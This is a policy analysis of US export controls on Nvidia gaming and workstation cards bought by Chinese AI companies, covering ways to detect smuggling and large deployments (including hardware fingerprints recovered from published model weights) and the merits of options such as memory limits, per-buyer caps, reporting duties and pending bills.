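These figures concern data-centre chips, which usually travel in expensive servers and have few plausible buyers. One broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Gaming cards are cheaper and have legitimate buyers almost everywhere, so the detection rate for smuggled 5090s is probably lower.

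Shops sell gaming cards one or two at a time, and a retailer can't easily tell whether a customer who buys five is smuggling them or equipping a small animation studio. The retailer can limit purchases, look for repeated orders to the same address, or ask buyers to promise not to export the card. The retailer still won't know where the card goes, but a buyer who has made that promise will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know the rules.

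Retail buying becomes easier to notice as it grows. Collecting 100,000 cards in a year, five at a time, would take about 55 purchases every day. Buying on that scale could empty shelves and raise prices, but so could demand from gamers and American AI developers. The 5090's price rise in China, for example, does not show whether one organisation or thousands of small ones are buying.

### Data centres

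If one company put 700,000 cards on a single site, it would need about 1 gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites can photograph the construction work, substations and rows of cooling equipment. Analysts can use the power and cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity a site could use, which limits how many chips it could run. The grid operator would also have to plan for the extra demand.

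A satellite picture would reveal a large computing project, but not that it depended on American graphics cards. A building full of Pro 5500s looks much like one full of Huawei Ascends, and China is building data centres for both.

Smaller sites are harder to pick out. The next table shows the same 700,000 cards divided among 8 sites or 64. It allows 1.46 kilowatts per card, which covers the card itself, its share of the server and network, and cooling. The last column shows the useful training compute in 100 days, after the 1.5-fold penalty for splitting a run among eight groups. For 64 sites, it assumes a second 1.5-fold penalty for splitting each group into eight again.

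| Sites | Cards per site | Power per site | Useful compute in 100 days, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700,000 | 1,020 MW | 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 8 | 87,500 | 128 MW | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 64 | about 10,900 | 16 MW | 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

By this estimate, using eight sites wastes a third of the cards' computing power, equivalent to about $2.7 billion of an $8 billion purchase. Extrapolating to 64 sites raises the waste to 56%, or $4.4 billion. The company would also need more buildings, staff and spare parts.

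The penalty for spreading the cards may be smaller, because the limit on batch size gives a company reason to divide 700,000 cards into groups even on one site. Putting those groups in different places might then add fairly little to the penalty. The links between sites need not be expensive. For a model with 500 billion weights, each site would send about a terabyte at every exchange, which takes 80 seconds on a 100-gigabit line.

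A single useful training run may not need a large site. One estimate, discussed below, is that DeepSeek's V4-Flash would have needed 1,000 to 1,500 data-centre Blackwell chips for six to eight weeks. Doing the same work in the same time would take roughly 8,000 to 12,000 Pro 5500s at the same utilisation, and they would draw about 12 to 18 megawatts. Utilisation would probably be lower on the Pro 5500s, but even twice as many would fit in an ordinary-sized data centre.

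Inference is even easier to overlook because each card can answer users on its own. Companies can spread the cards over many cities with almost no loss of performance, and they have ordinary reasons to do so, such as being closer to customers.

Governments can also use unpublished intelligence. A senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were believed to be in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The official would not say how DeepSeek got them. Careless operators sometimes reveal their hardware. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* mentions that someone found Nvidia B300s exposed on China Telecom's network.

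Job adverts can also reveal which chips a company is using or exploring. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) treats ByteDance's references to several lines of chips as clear evidence that the company is exploring them. The Chinese developer Z.ai stated in an advert that its team had trained an image model entirely on domestic chips. But adverts rarely show how many chips a company has. They would also be less useful for detecting workstation cards, because engineers can use CUDA to program both these and Nvidia's data-centre chips.

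### Location checks

Nvidia is developing a feature to track the location of Blackwell and later chips, according to a Reuters report cited in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. The Pro 5500 and the RTX 5090 are both Blackwell chips, but it is unclear whether the feature will cover them. The report appeared amid allegations about smuggled data-centre chips.

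Current proposals for location checks mostly rely on measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled there and back in that time, so the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow answer proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

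The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so the server knows which chip it has reached. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip could extract the key. They propose recognising each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. The method would have to be far more reliable to work on millions of chips. If it mistook one chip for another once in a million comparisons, checking one chip against a register of a million would produce about one false match.

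These checks could help find smuggled 5090s, which are not supposed to be in China. They would only confirm that a lawful Pro 5500 was where Nvidia had sold it. A response time that locates a card to within a few hundred kilometres cannot show whether 10,000 cards share a building, let alone whether they are training one model. To determine that, Nvidia would need data on how the cards were connected and used.

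Beijing might object to either kind of monitoring. About 600,000 H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for clearance to enter China, and Fernholz says one of several possible reasons is fear that the chips contain surveillance technology. If Nvidia added tracking to its workstation cards, Chinese regulators could block their import.

### Traces in published models

A finished model can also contain evidence about the chips used to make it. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, reported numerical patterns in six Chinese models that pointed to Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips. The models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation.

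Before training begins, a program fills the model with random-looking numbers. A formula generates them from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. PyTorch, the most widely used software for this work, divides the job among the GPU's threads, which are parallel streams of calculation. The thread count determines where each number ends up in the model.

Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example. With 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, it puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who recovers the seed and this spacing can work out how many threads the chip used.

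Training changes most of a model's starting weights but leaves some unchanged, such as any reserved for symbols that never appear in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of random seed and thread layout for ones that reproduced these unchanged weights, then checked the results on weights he had left out of the search.

DePue also ran the program on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights. An H100 could not reproduce the preserved rows of V4-Flash, but it reproduced those of the earlier DeepSeek-V3, which the B300 could not. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 rows he tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3.

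### How reliable is the method?

A coincidence is very unlikely. In a search of six trillion combinations, some will match fairly well by luck, and DePue calculated that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above the average. The strongest matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above the average.

DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. However, 24 correct answers are still statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. It is harder to tell how often the method misses a chip. DePue found no recognisable pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the lack of a pattern is weak evidence of which chips a developer used.

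AMD's MI300X can imitate the Blackwell layouts if its owner switches off about half of its processing units. For V4-Flash, DePue found 377 preserved values on which Nvidia and AMD chips give different results, and 363 of them matched Nvidia while none matched AMD. He could not rule out AMD chips for the other five models but thought them unlikely, because someone would have had to set up every chip in this unusual way.

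Outside checking of the results is limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently checked them, but he did not name the researchers. By 14 November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and the public code repository covered only five sets of weights and left out DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro.

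The patterns show which type of chip created the starting numbers. A developer could have trained the model on other chips afterwards, so the result "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training", according to the study, as quoted by The Vanguard. News reports went beyond this evidence in stating that the companies trained these models on Blackwell chips. The patterns also don't show where the chips were or who owned them, so a Chinese company may have rented them abroad.

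DePue's estimates of chip numbers are weaker evidence, because he based them on the size of each model and its training data rather than on the patterns. Assuming 35% utilisation, he estimated that V4-Flash used 1,000 to 1,500 chips, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500. He estimated about 12,000 for the five largest runs together, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.

### Can it tell a workstation card from a data-centre chip?

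In principle it can, because they have different numbers of threads. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 132 processing units for Hopper chips and 148 or 152 for Blackwell data-centre chips, each with 2,048 threads. Nvidia's documentation lists 1,536 threads per unit for gaming and workstation cards of the Blackwell generation. Multiplying the two gives the number that matters for the pattern in a large set of weights:

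| Chip | Processing units | Threads in total | Export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800, H100 SXM, H200 | 132 | 270,336 | Licence required; H800 exempt until 2023 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | Licence required |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | Licence required |
| RTX Pro 6000 (workstation editions) | 188 | 288,768 | Licence or notification |
| RTX 5090 | 170 | 261,120 | Licence or notification |
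| RTX Pro 5500 | 170 | 261,120 | Reportedly compliant |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 156 | 239,616 | Reportedly compliant |
| RTX Pro 5000 | 110 | 168,960 | Probably compliant |

None of the workstation cards has the same total as a Blackwell data-centre chip, so the six models' patterns probably did not come from lawful workstation cards. The totals are calculated from the specifications, and DePue's reported hardware tests covered an H100, a B300, a GB200 and an MI300X, but no workstation card.

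However, the method cannot distinguish the restricted RTX 5090 from the lawful Pro 5500, because both have 170 active units and the pattern does not depend on memory. A Chinese model whose pattern matched 261,120 threads would suggest that its developer had used commercial GPUs, but would not show whether the developer had bought them lawfully. Hopper chips pose a similar problem, because the once-exempt H800 leaves the same pattern as the H100.

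Much of what Chinese companies do with the cards would leave no such trace. Running a finished model does not change its weights, so the method cannot detect inference, which is the main reported use of the Pro 5500. Fine-tuning usually starts from existing weights and keeps their pattern. Kimi K2.7-Code, for example, has mostly Hopper-era weights and only a small part that matches the B200 or B300. The method also needs published weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a model that a company keeps private.

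Developers do not always disclose which chips they used for training. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it analysed. Developers may also remove evidence. Before one DeepSeek release, the US official who spoke to Reuters expected the company to remove technical traces of American chips. If that release was V4, some traces remained.

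### From noticing to stopping

Outsiders usually learn which chips a model was trained on only after its developer has released it. By then it is too late to stop the training, and anyone can download the weights, though the information may still help the US government decide which suppliers to investigate.

Smuggling investigations can take effect before charges become public. According to Epoch AI, BIS had put a hold on Super Micro shipments to one buyer long before the indictment was made public. But American officials can do little to recover chips once they reach China, where selling restricted chips is not illegal. Limited resources also constrain enforcement. IAPS described BIS as understaffed and dependent on outdated tools, and Fernholz reports criticism in 2026 that Commerce Department investigators had failed to uncover suspicious chip buyers.

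For cards exported legally, Washington's main option is to change the rules for future shipments. It could act quickly, as it did with the H20, and Nvidia's slow deliveries of the Pro 5500 would give it time. If China received 700,000 cards at an even pace during 2027 and the United States stopped exports at the end of June, about 350,000 would already be in China, equivalent to at most 106,000 H100s. Their owners could keep using them and move them from inference to training without importing anything else.

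## Why are chips with civilian uses hard to control, and what could be changed?

Export lawyers use the term "dual-use" for goods with both civilian and military uses. Graphics cards are hard to control because an owner can change what a card does by running a different program. A Pro 5500 can render a film, simulate the airflow around a car, answer a chatbot's users or search satellite photographs for warships. The hardware is the same for all of these jobs, and the seller can't see which one the buyer uses it for.

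BIS classifies a card by its speed and the market its maker intended it for, but it can't tell from either how the card will be used. An animation studio may need hundreds of fast cards, while a program that spots vehicles in drone footage can run on a single slow one.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in December 2026 that Nvidia probably had "controls like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia makes video game chips and is also the main supplier of AI chips, and it uses the same silicon for both. Checks that make sense for a server full of B300s would be unreasonable for a graphics card bought to play games.

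### Military and security buyers

There is little published evidence that Chinese military or security bodies buy gaming cards. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes four examples from Chinese government documents, and only one mentions gaming cards. In that example, Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for ten RTX 4090s and two A800 data-centre chips to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS flagged the tender because the university has supplied a ship design institute ultimately owned by the China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a state-owned defence manufacturer.

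The link is indirect, and remote-controlled cranes are ordinary port equipment, so the tender does not show that the Chinese military wanted the cards. But gaming cards can supply most of a small project's computing power. The ten 4090s have a combined peak of about 3,300 TFLOP/s in their faster 16-bit mode, five times that of the two A800s. All twelve chips together are equivalent to only about four H100s.

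In two of the other cases, an institute under the industry ministry bought four A100s for a communications platform, and Minzu University of China bought a facial recognition server for its classrooms. C4ADS considers the server a concern because China uses facial recognition to monitor ethnic minorities, but it does not identify the server's chips.

The evidence is stronger for data-centre hardware. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites a Reuters report that buyers of Super Micro servers included two universities with close ties to the Chinese military, both already on the Entity List.

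Export controls on graphics cards will almost certainly fail if the aim is to keep the cards away from the Chinese military altogether, because a laboratory that needs ten can get them from a shop. The controls could plausibly limit China's total computing power, which ten cards would barely affect but a few million would noticeably increase. The Pro 5500 matters mainly because Chinese companies have ordered so many.

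### Drawing the line by market or by specification

IAPS recommended that BIS keep the distinction between data-centre chips and other chips for now, and eventually replace it with a technical definition. It thought a precise definition would be very hard to write because chip designers would find ways round it, and it knew of no proposal that was good enough.

The market test is easy to get round because the maker produces most of the evidence. Nvidia chooses a card's name, writes its data sheet and decides which customers to advertise it to, and it can change all of these much more cheaply than the chip itself. It already sells the RTX Pro 6000 in workstation and server versions with the same die and memory.

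IAPS also noted that chipmakers normally have a commercial reason to keep gaming cards bad at AI, since this pushes businesses towards more expensive data-centre chips. It warned that this incentive could reverse if such cards became the only way to earn money from Chinese AI companies. By 2026 that had more or less happened. Nvidia was earning almost nothing from selling chips to Chinese data centres, according to an August company statement cited in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Two months later, three Chinese companies had reportedly ordered over $35 billion worth of workstation cards. Nvidia now has good reason to make those cards as useful for AI as the law allows.

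When controls set technical limits, chipmakers can design chips that fall just below them. The RTX 4090D is about 2% below the TPP threshold and the RTX 5090D about 1%. The Pro 5500's memory bandwidth is 0.14% below the apparent limit of 1,400 GB per second.

A chip designed to stay within the export limit complies with the rules, so it is a problem only if the limit is too high or measures the wrong thing. Total processing performance (TPP) is measured per card, but a company like ByteDance can buy hundreds of thousands of cards. The performance density test was meant to deal with this, but it does not apply to civilian cards below 4,800 TPP.

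The Pro 5500 benefits from weaknesses in both tests. If it is legal, the most likely reason is that its workstation label exempts it from the density test and Nvidia has slowed it enough to stay below 4,800 TPP. Three internet companies could hardly need 3 million desktop workstations, but the buyers' plans do not affect the card's status under BIS's test.

BIS could stop distinguishing chips by market and apply the data-centre limits to all of them. A card with the Pro 5500's die would have to stay below about 2,400 TPP, half the present ceiling. But the limits would also cover much weaker gaming cards. A card with a quarter of the RTX 5090's TPP would need at least a notification if its die were smaller than about 520 square millimetres, and a full licence if smaller than about 280. Chinese gamers, most of whom have nothing to do with AI, would have to accept slower cards or wait for permission.

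### Licence exceptions and listed companies

IAPS suggested two narrower changes. BIS could refuse the licence exception for civilian chips when the buyer is on the Entity List or has close ties to a company that is. It could also refuse the exception for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI jobs.

These changes would affect the RTX 5090 and the workstation editions of the RTX Pro 6000, which need the exception. They would not affect cards below 4,800 TPP, which don't need it. Nvidia's current cards for China therefore seem to be unaffected.

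The Entity List reaches further, because it can require a licence even for an export-compliant card. But a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary. Feith describes a rule that would have extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by a listed one. The US government shelved it after China threatened to retaliate. A revived rule would cover some workstation cards without affecting gamers, though sellers would have to investigate who owns their customers. It would not apply to orders from companies that are neither listed nor owned by listed ones.

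BIS could restrict the Pro 5500 for everyone in China by sending Nvidia a letter, as it did with the H20. A letter is quick, but chipmakers cannot plan around a limit that may change after they have built a product to meet it. Washington restricted the H20 although Nvidia had designed it to comply with the rules, and later allowed the much more powerful H200. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*, the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks alleges that officials wrote the H200 rules around Nvidia and then presented them as industry-wide rules. Private letters to single companies would make such suspicions harder to dispel.

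### Checks by sellers

A few American companies dominate the market for gaming cards, so IAPS thinks better checks by those companies could expose more smuggling. It proposes making the checks a condition of the licence exception. It also says the companies should not supply high-end cards to distributors if there is a reasonable risk that the cards will end up in a data centre.

Controls are weakest after the first sale. C4ADS found that regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the purchases it studied, and it wants BIS to enforce stronger checks on such intermediaries. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). His description is probably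 accurate for gaming cards, although he had an obvious interest in blaming the supply chain.

Buyers of the Pro 5500 are acting openly, so a check would only confirm that ByteDance wants the cards and may lawfully have them. For tighter control, BIS would have to set conditions on how buyers use the cards, as it did with the H200.

Mast called the requirement for buyers to screen their own customers significant. But according to Telegraph India's *US lawmakers question Trump's decision to allow Nvidia to sell AI chips*, Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, objected that the rule would create a great deal of work for the Commerce Department and depend on Chinese buyers telling the truth about their customers. His objection applies even more strongly to workstation cards, which are cheaper and more numerous. BIS had asked for $223 million for fiscal year 2025,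 up from $191 million, and IAPS urged Congress to approve the request. That 17% increase would not pay for close supervision of millions of cards.

### Counting memory and links

A limit on arithmetic speed alone does not cover much of what makes a chip useful for AI, including fast memory. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, supported a ban on Nvidia's H20 partly because of its fast memory. BIS also appears to limit memory bandwidth, which addresses that gap.

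Lowering the memory bandwidth limit further would hurt some kinds of AI work much more than others. If BIS halved it to 700 GB per second, a card running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights could generate at most 10 tokens per second for a single user, instead of 20. Reading a 10,000-token prompt, a step called prefill, would still take about 2.3 seconds, because fetching the weights would take only 0.1 seconds of that. Companies could therefore keep using the cards for prefill. Games also need fast memory, so the lower limit would hurt gamers too.

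A limit on memory capacity would separate the two markets better. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB and the Pro 5500 has 84 GB. With a limit of 32 GB, the same 70 GB model would need at least three cards instead of one, and most gamers would not be affected. Film studios and engineering firms would suffer, since they buy workstation cards partly for their memory. Chinese workshops could undo some of the effect by soldering on more memory, as they already do with gaming cards.

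A limit on links between cards would do little, because the Pro 5500 connects only through a PCIe slot. Cutting that slot's speed to a quarter would slow tensor parallelism, in which cards share each layer of a model. But in the pipeline described earlier, the transfer between cards would take only about 8 milliseconds, against 350 milliseconds of computing. Inference on a single card would hardly change.

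In July 2025, Moolenaar proposed a moving limit that would keep American chips sold to China just ahead of the best chip China can make at scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. American companies could then compete with Huawei without giving China anything it couldn't make for itself.

This rule would probably permit the Pro 5500. At its legal maximum the card is equivalent to 0.30 of an H100, while Huawei's chips are equivalent to between 0.34 and 0.77, by ChinaTalk's figures. Even the restricted RTX 5090, at 0.42, might be allowed. But the rule is based on the quality of single chips, and China's main problem is quantity. Moolenaar himself expected SMIC to make about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2025 while American companies installed more than 14 million AI processors. In a shortage that severe, a million cards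 no better than Huawei's would still help China considerably.

### Limits on quantity

A cap limits quantity directly, and BIS already caps H200 sales to China at half of American sales. The same formula would not work for the Pro 5500, because Americans can buy the faster RTX Pro 6000 and have little reason to buy a slower card. If Americans bought 50,000 Pro 5500s, the cap would allow China 25,000 and block most Chinese orders.

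BIS could instead set a limit for each buyer. Burga proposed this in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* for countries that American rules of January 2025 placed between close allies and adversaries. Those rules let a company import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, equal to about 1,700 H100s. Burga would have cut this to 3.2 million in less trusted countries unless the chips had approved security features. The government stopped enforcing the rules in May 2025, and Burga did not intend the easier terms for China, but the two limits give a sense of scale. A Pro 5500 has 4,800 TPP, so the higher limit would allow each company about 5,600 of them a year and the lower limit about 670.

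Buyers could get round such a limit by using shell companies. Burga says smugglers can set one up in hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. Buying a million cards would take about 180 companies under the higher limit or 1,500 under the lower one. That might work for a smuggling network, but it would be risky for Alibaba or Tencent, which have a lot to lose if they are caught.

Of all the options, a duty to report large orders seems to offer the most benefit for the least burden on ordinary buyers. It would help BIS keep monitoring where gaming cards go, as IAPS recommended. If the threshold were 3.2 million TPP, Tansun's order for 20,000 cards would be about thirty times the threshold, while a studio buying 50 would not have to do anything. Reporting would not stop a sale, but it would let BIS see a build-up before most of the cards had been shipped.

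### Cards that work badly in clusters

Makers could also build cards that are harder to combine. IAPS recommends that they look for technical ways to make gaming cards more distinct from data-centre chips, so BIS can target its controls more precisely. Burga lists several mechanisms for data-centre chips, including links deliberately made too slow for training, chips sold in fixed sets, and operating licences that the owner must renew.

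Some of these mechanisms need years of research, and Burga does not trust any of them in China, where the state could help to defeat them. The Tsinghua researchers who trained Puro-2B got round a simpler restriction, the limits in Nvidia's driver, by modifying the software, though a restriction built into the silicon would be harder to remove.

Even a perfect restriction on clusters would not affect most of the reported demand, because many models can run inference on a single card. Such a restriction would still be useful if Washington's main concern were training. In that case, BIS could also make more use of its existing restriction on Chinese supercomputers. Moolenaar argued that Tencent's H20 cluster for training Hunyuan-Large probably met the definition of a supercomputer. A few thousand linked Pro 5500s might too, although a seller needs a licence only if it knows about the cluster.

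### What the bills in Congress would do

Congress was considering several bills on AI chips in late 2026. A Senate version of the annual defence bill already included three of them, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*. An older proposal, the SAFE Chips Act, dates from December 2025 and appears in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). As their supporters and the press describe them, none is aimed at workstation cards:

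| Bill | Main provisions | Likely effect on the Pro 5500 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Limits exports of the most capable AI chips; Commerce must notify Congress before approving sensitive licences | None while the card needs no licence |
| SAFE Chips Act | Commerce must refuse licences for chips stronger than those already permitted, for at least 30 months; 30 days' notice to Congress of rule changes | None on current sales, but the notice could delay a new restriction |
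| Chip Security Act | Makers must track advanced AI chips and report suspected diversion | Depends on how the law defines an advanced chip |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets Commerce regulate rented computing power | More demand, if Chinese firms lose foreign capacity |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools | More demand, if China makes fewer chips |

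Legislators have concentrated on other routes. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access when he opened the December hearing, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, made similar complaints about overseas data centres and Megaspeed in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). Their focus could change quickly, and UDN's *陸企傳改搶輝達桌上型電腦晶片訓練AI 下單逾1,000萬顆* suggests that the Pro 5500 could face a review if members of Congress come to see it as a way round the controls.

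### Is there a gap worth closing?

Those who want tighter controls base their argument on China's shortage of computing power. Feith calls it China's main weakness in the AI race and notes that Chinese developers complain about it themselves. If he is right, any legal card that eases the shortage works against American policy, even one used only for inference, because it frees better chips for training. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington more generally of protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

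The main argument against banning compliant cards is that the gap in the controls is small so far. A million of these cards would equal about 1.2% of the AI computing power the United States was expected to produce in 2026. A ban could also push some buyers towards smuggled RTX 5090s, which are faster and whose owners are harder for Washington to identify. Both arguments would be much weaker if Nvidia filled all 6 million reported orders, because the cards could then nearly match the combined output of Chinese chip companies to the end of 2027.

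Nvidia calls the controls "outdated", which is a fair criticism for gaming cards. The TPP threshold has not changed since 2022, while chips have become faster. The RTX 4090 exceeds it by 10% and the newer RTX 5090 by 40%. In a few years, the threshold may cover cards that are no longer considered high-end. A fixed threshold therefore burdens more ordinary buyers with each generation.

Supporters of the threshold can reply that better software has made a 4090 more useful for AI than it was in 2022. The threshold can rise as American chips improve if its purpose is to keep China a certain distance behind the United States, but it should stay where it is if its purpose is to deny China a particular capability.

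### Do the controls help Huawei?

Nvidia also argues more broadly that export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. In remarks prepared for a congressional interview on 1 December 2026, Huang compared AI with 5G, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead. He warned that companies such as Huawei could develop rival products in their home market and then sell them abroad, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. He also accepted that national security must set the boundaries of trade. The day before the interview, Nvidia had signalled that it was open to supporting limits on sales to American adversaries, which The Standard called a notable shift.

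Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without any comparable American controls. He argues that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2022, and that selling it more chips would only subsidise that effort. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also argued in January 2026 that chip sales would strengthen China's domestic industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Both Amodei and Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, have a commercial interest in the question, because Nvidia wants to sell to Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese companies.

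The Pro 5500 offers some evidence on this dispute. In December 2025 Huang said that Nvidia could not sell degraded chips to China because "they won't accept that" (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). Less than a year later, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered millions of Pro 5500s, which Nvidia appears to have slowed down for them. Evidently a weaker card can also keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, which undermines the case for selling them stronger ones. Nvidia could fairly answer that the companies are buying out of desperation and will leave once Huawei can supply them.

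A ban on workstation cards would probably not increase Huawei's sales much in the short term. The company already has more orders than it can fill, and extra demand would not give it more factory capacity or high-bandwidth memory. Higher prices could still help Huawei and its suppliers pay for expansion over several years. Controls on chipmaking tools are more relevant to slowing that expansion than controls on graphics cards. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that the controls on tools were crucial to keeping America's technological edge.

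### Beijing's interest

Beijing has its own reasons to restrict the cards. In September 2025 it told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. Regulators had concluded that Chinese processors performed about as well, according to Diena.lt's *Kinija imasi veiksmų prieš JAV technologijų gigantę*. Chinese chipmakers hoped to triple their output the following year, and officials thought that would meet domestic demand. Relying on Nvidia is also risky for China because the US government can block a product just by sending a letter.

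The forecast of demand was wrong. A year later, Chinese companies were trying to buy millions of workstation cards, and the industry ministry was reportedly ready to let them. Companies that had to wait for Huawei's chips would have fewer to serve their users. Beijing's caution about depending on American suppliers may still be sensible, but the policy seriously limits Chinese companies while domestic chips are scarce.

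Beijing's decisions also affect what American rules can achieve. If China blocks a card at customs, a generous American quota makes no difference, as Nvidia found when the Chinese government restricted sales of some H200 products. Chinese officials may also know more than American ones about who wants the Pro 5500. China's industry ministry has reportedly requested purchase plans, which BIS could probably obtain only through a new reporting rule.
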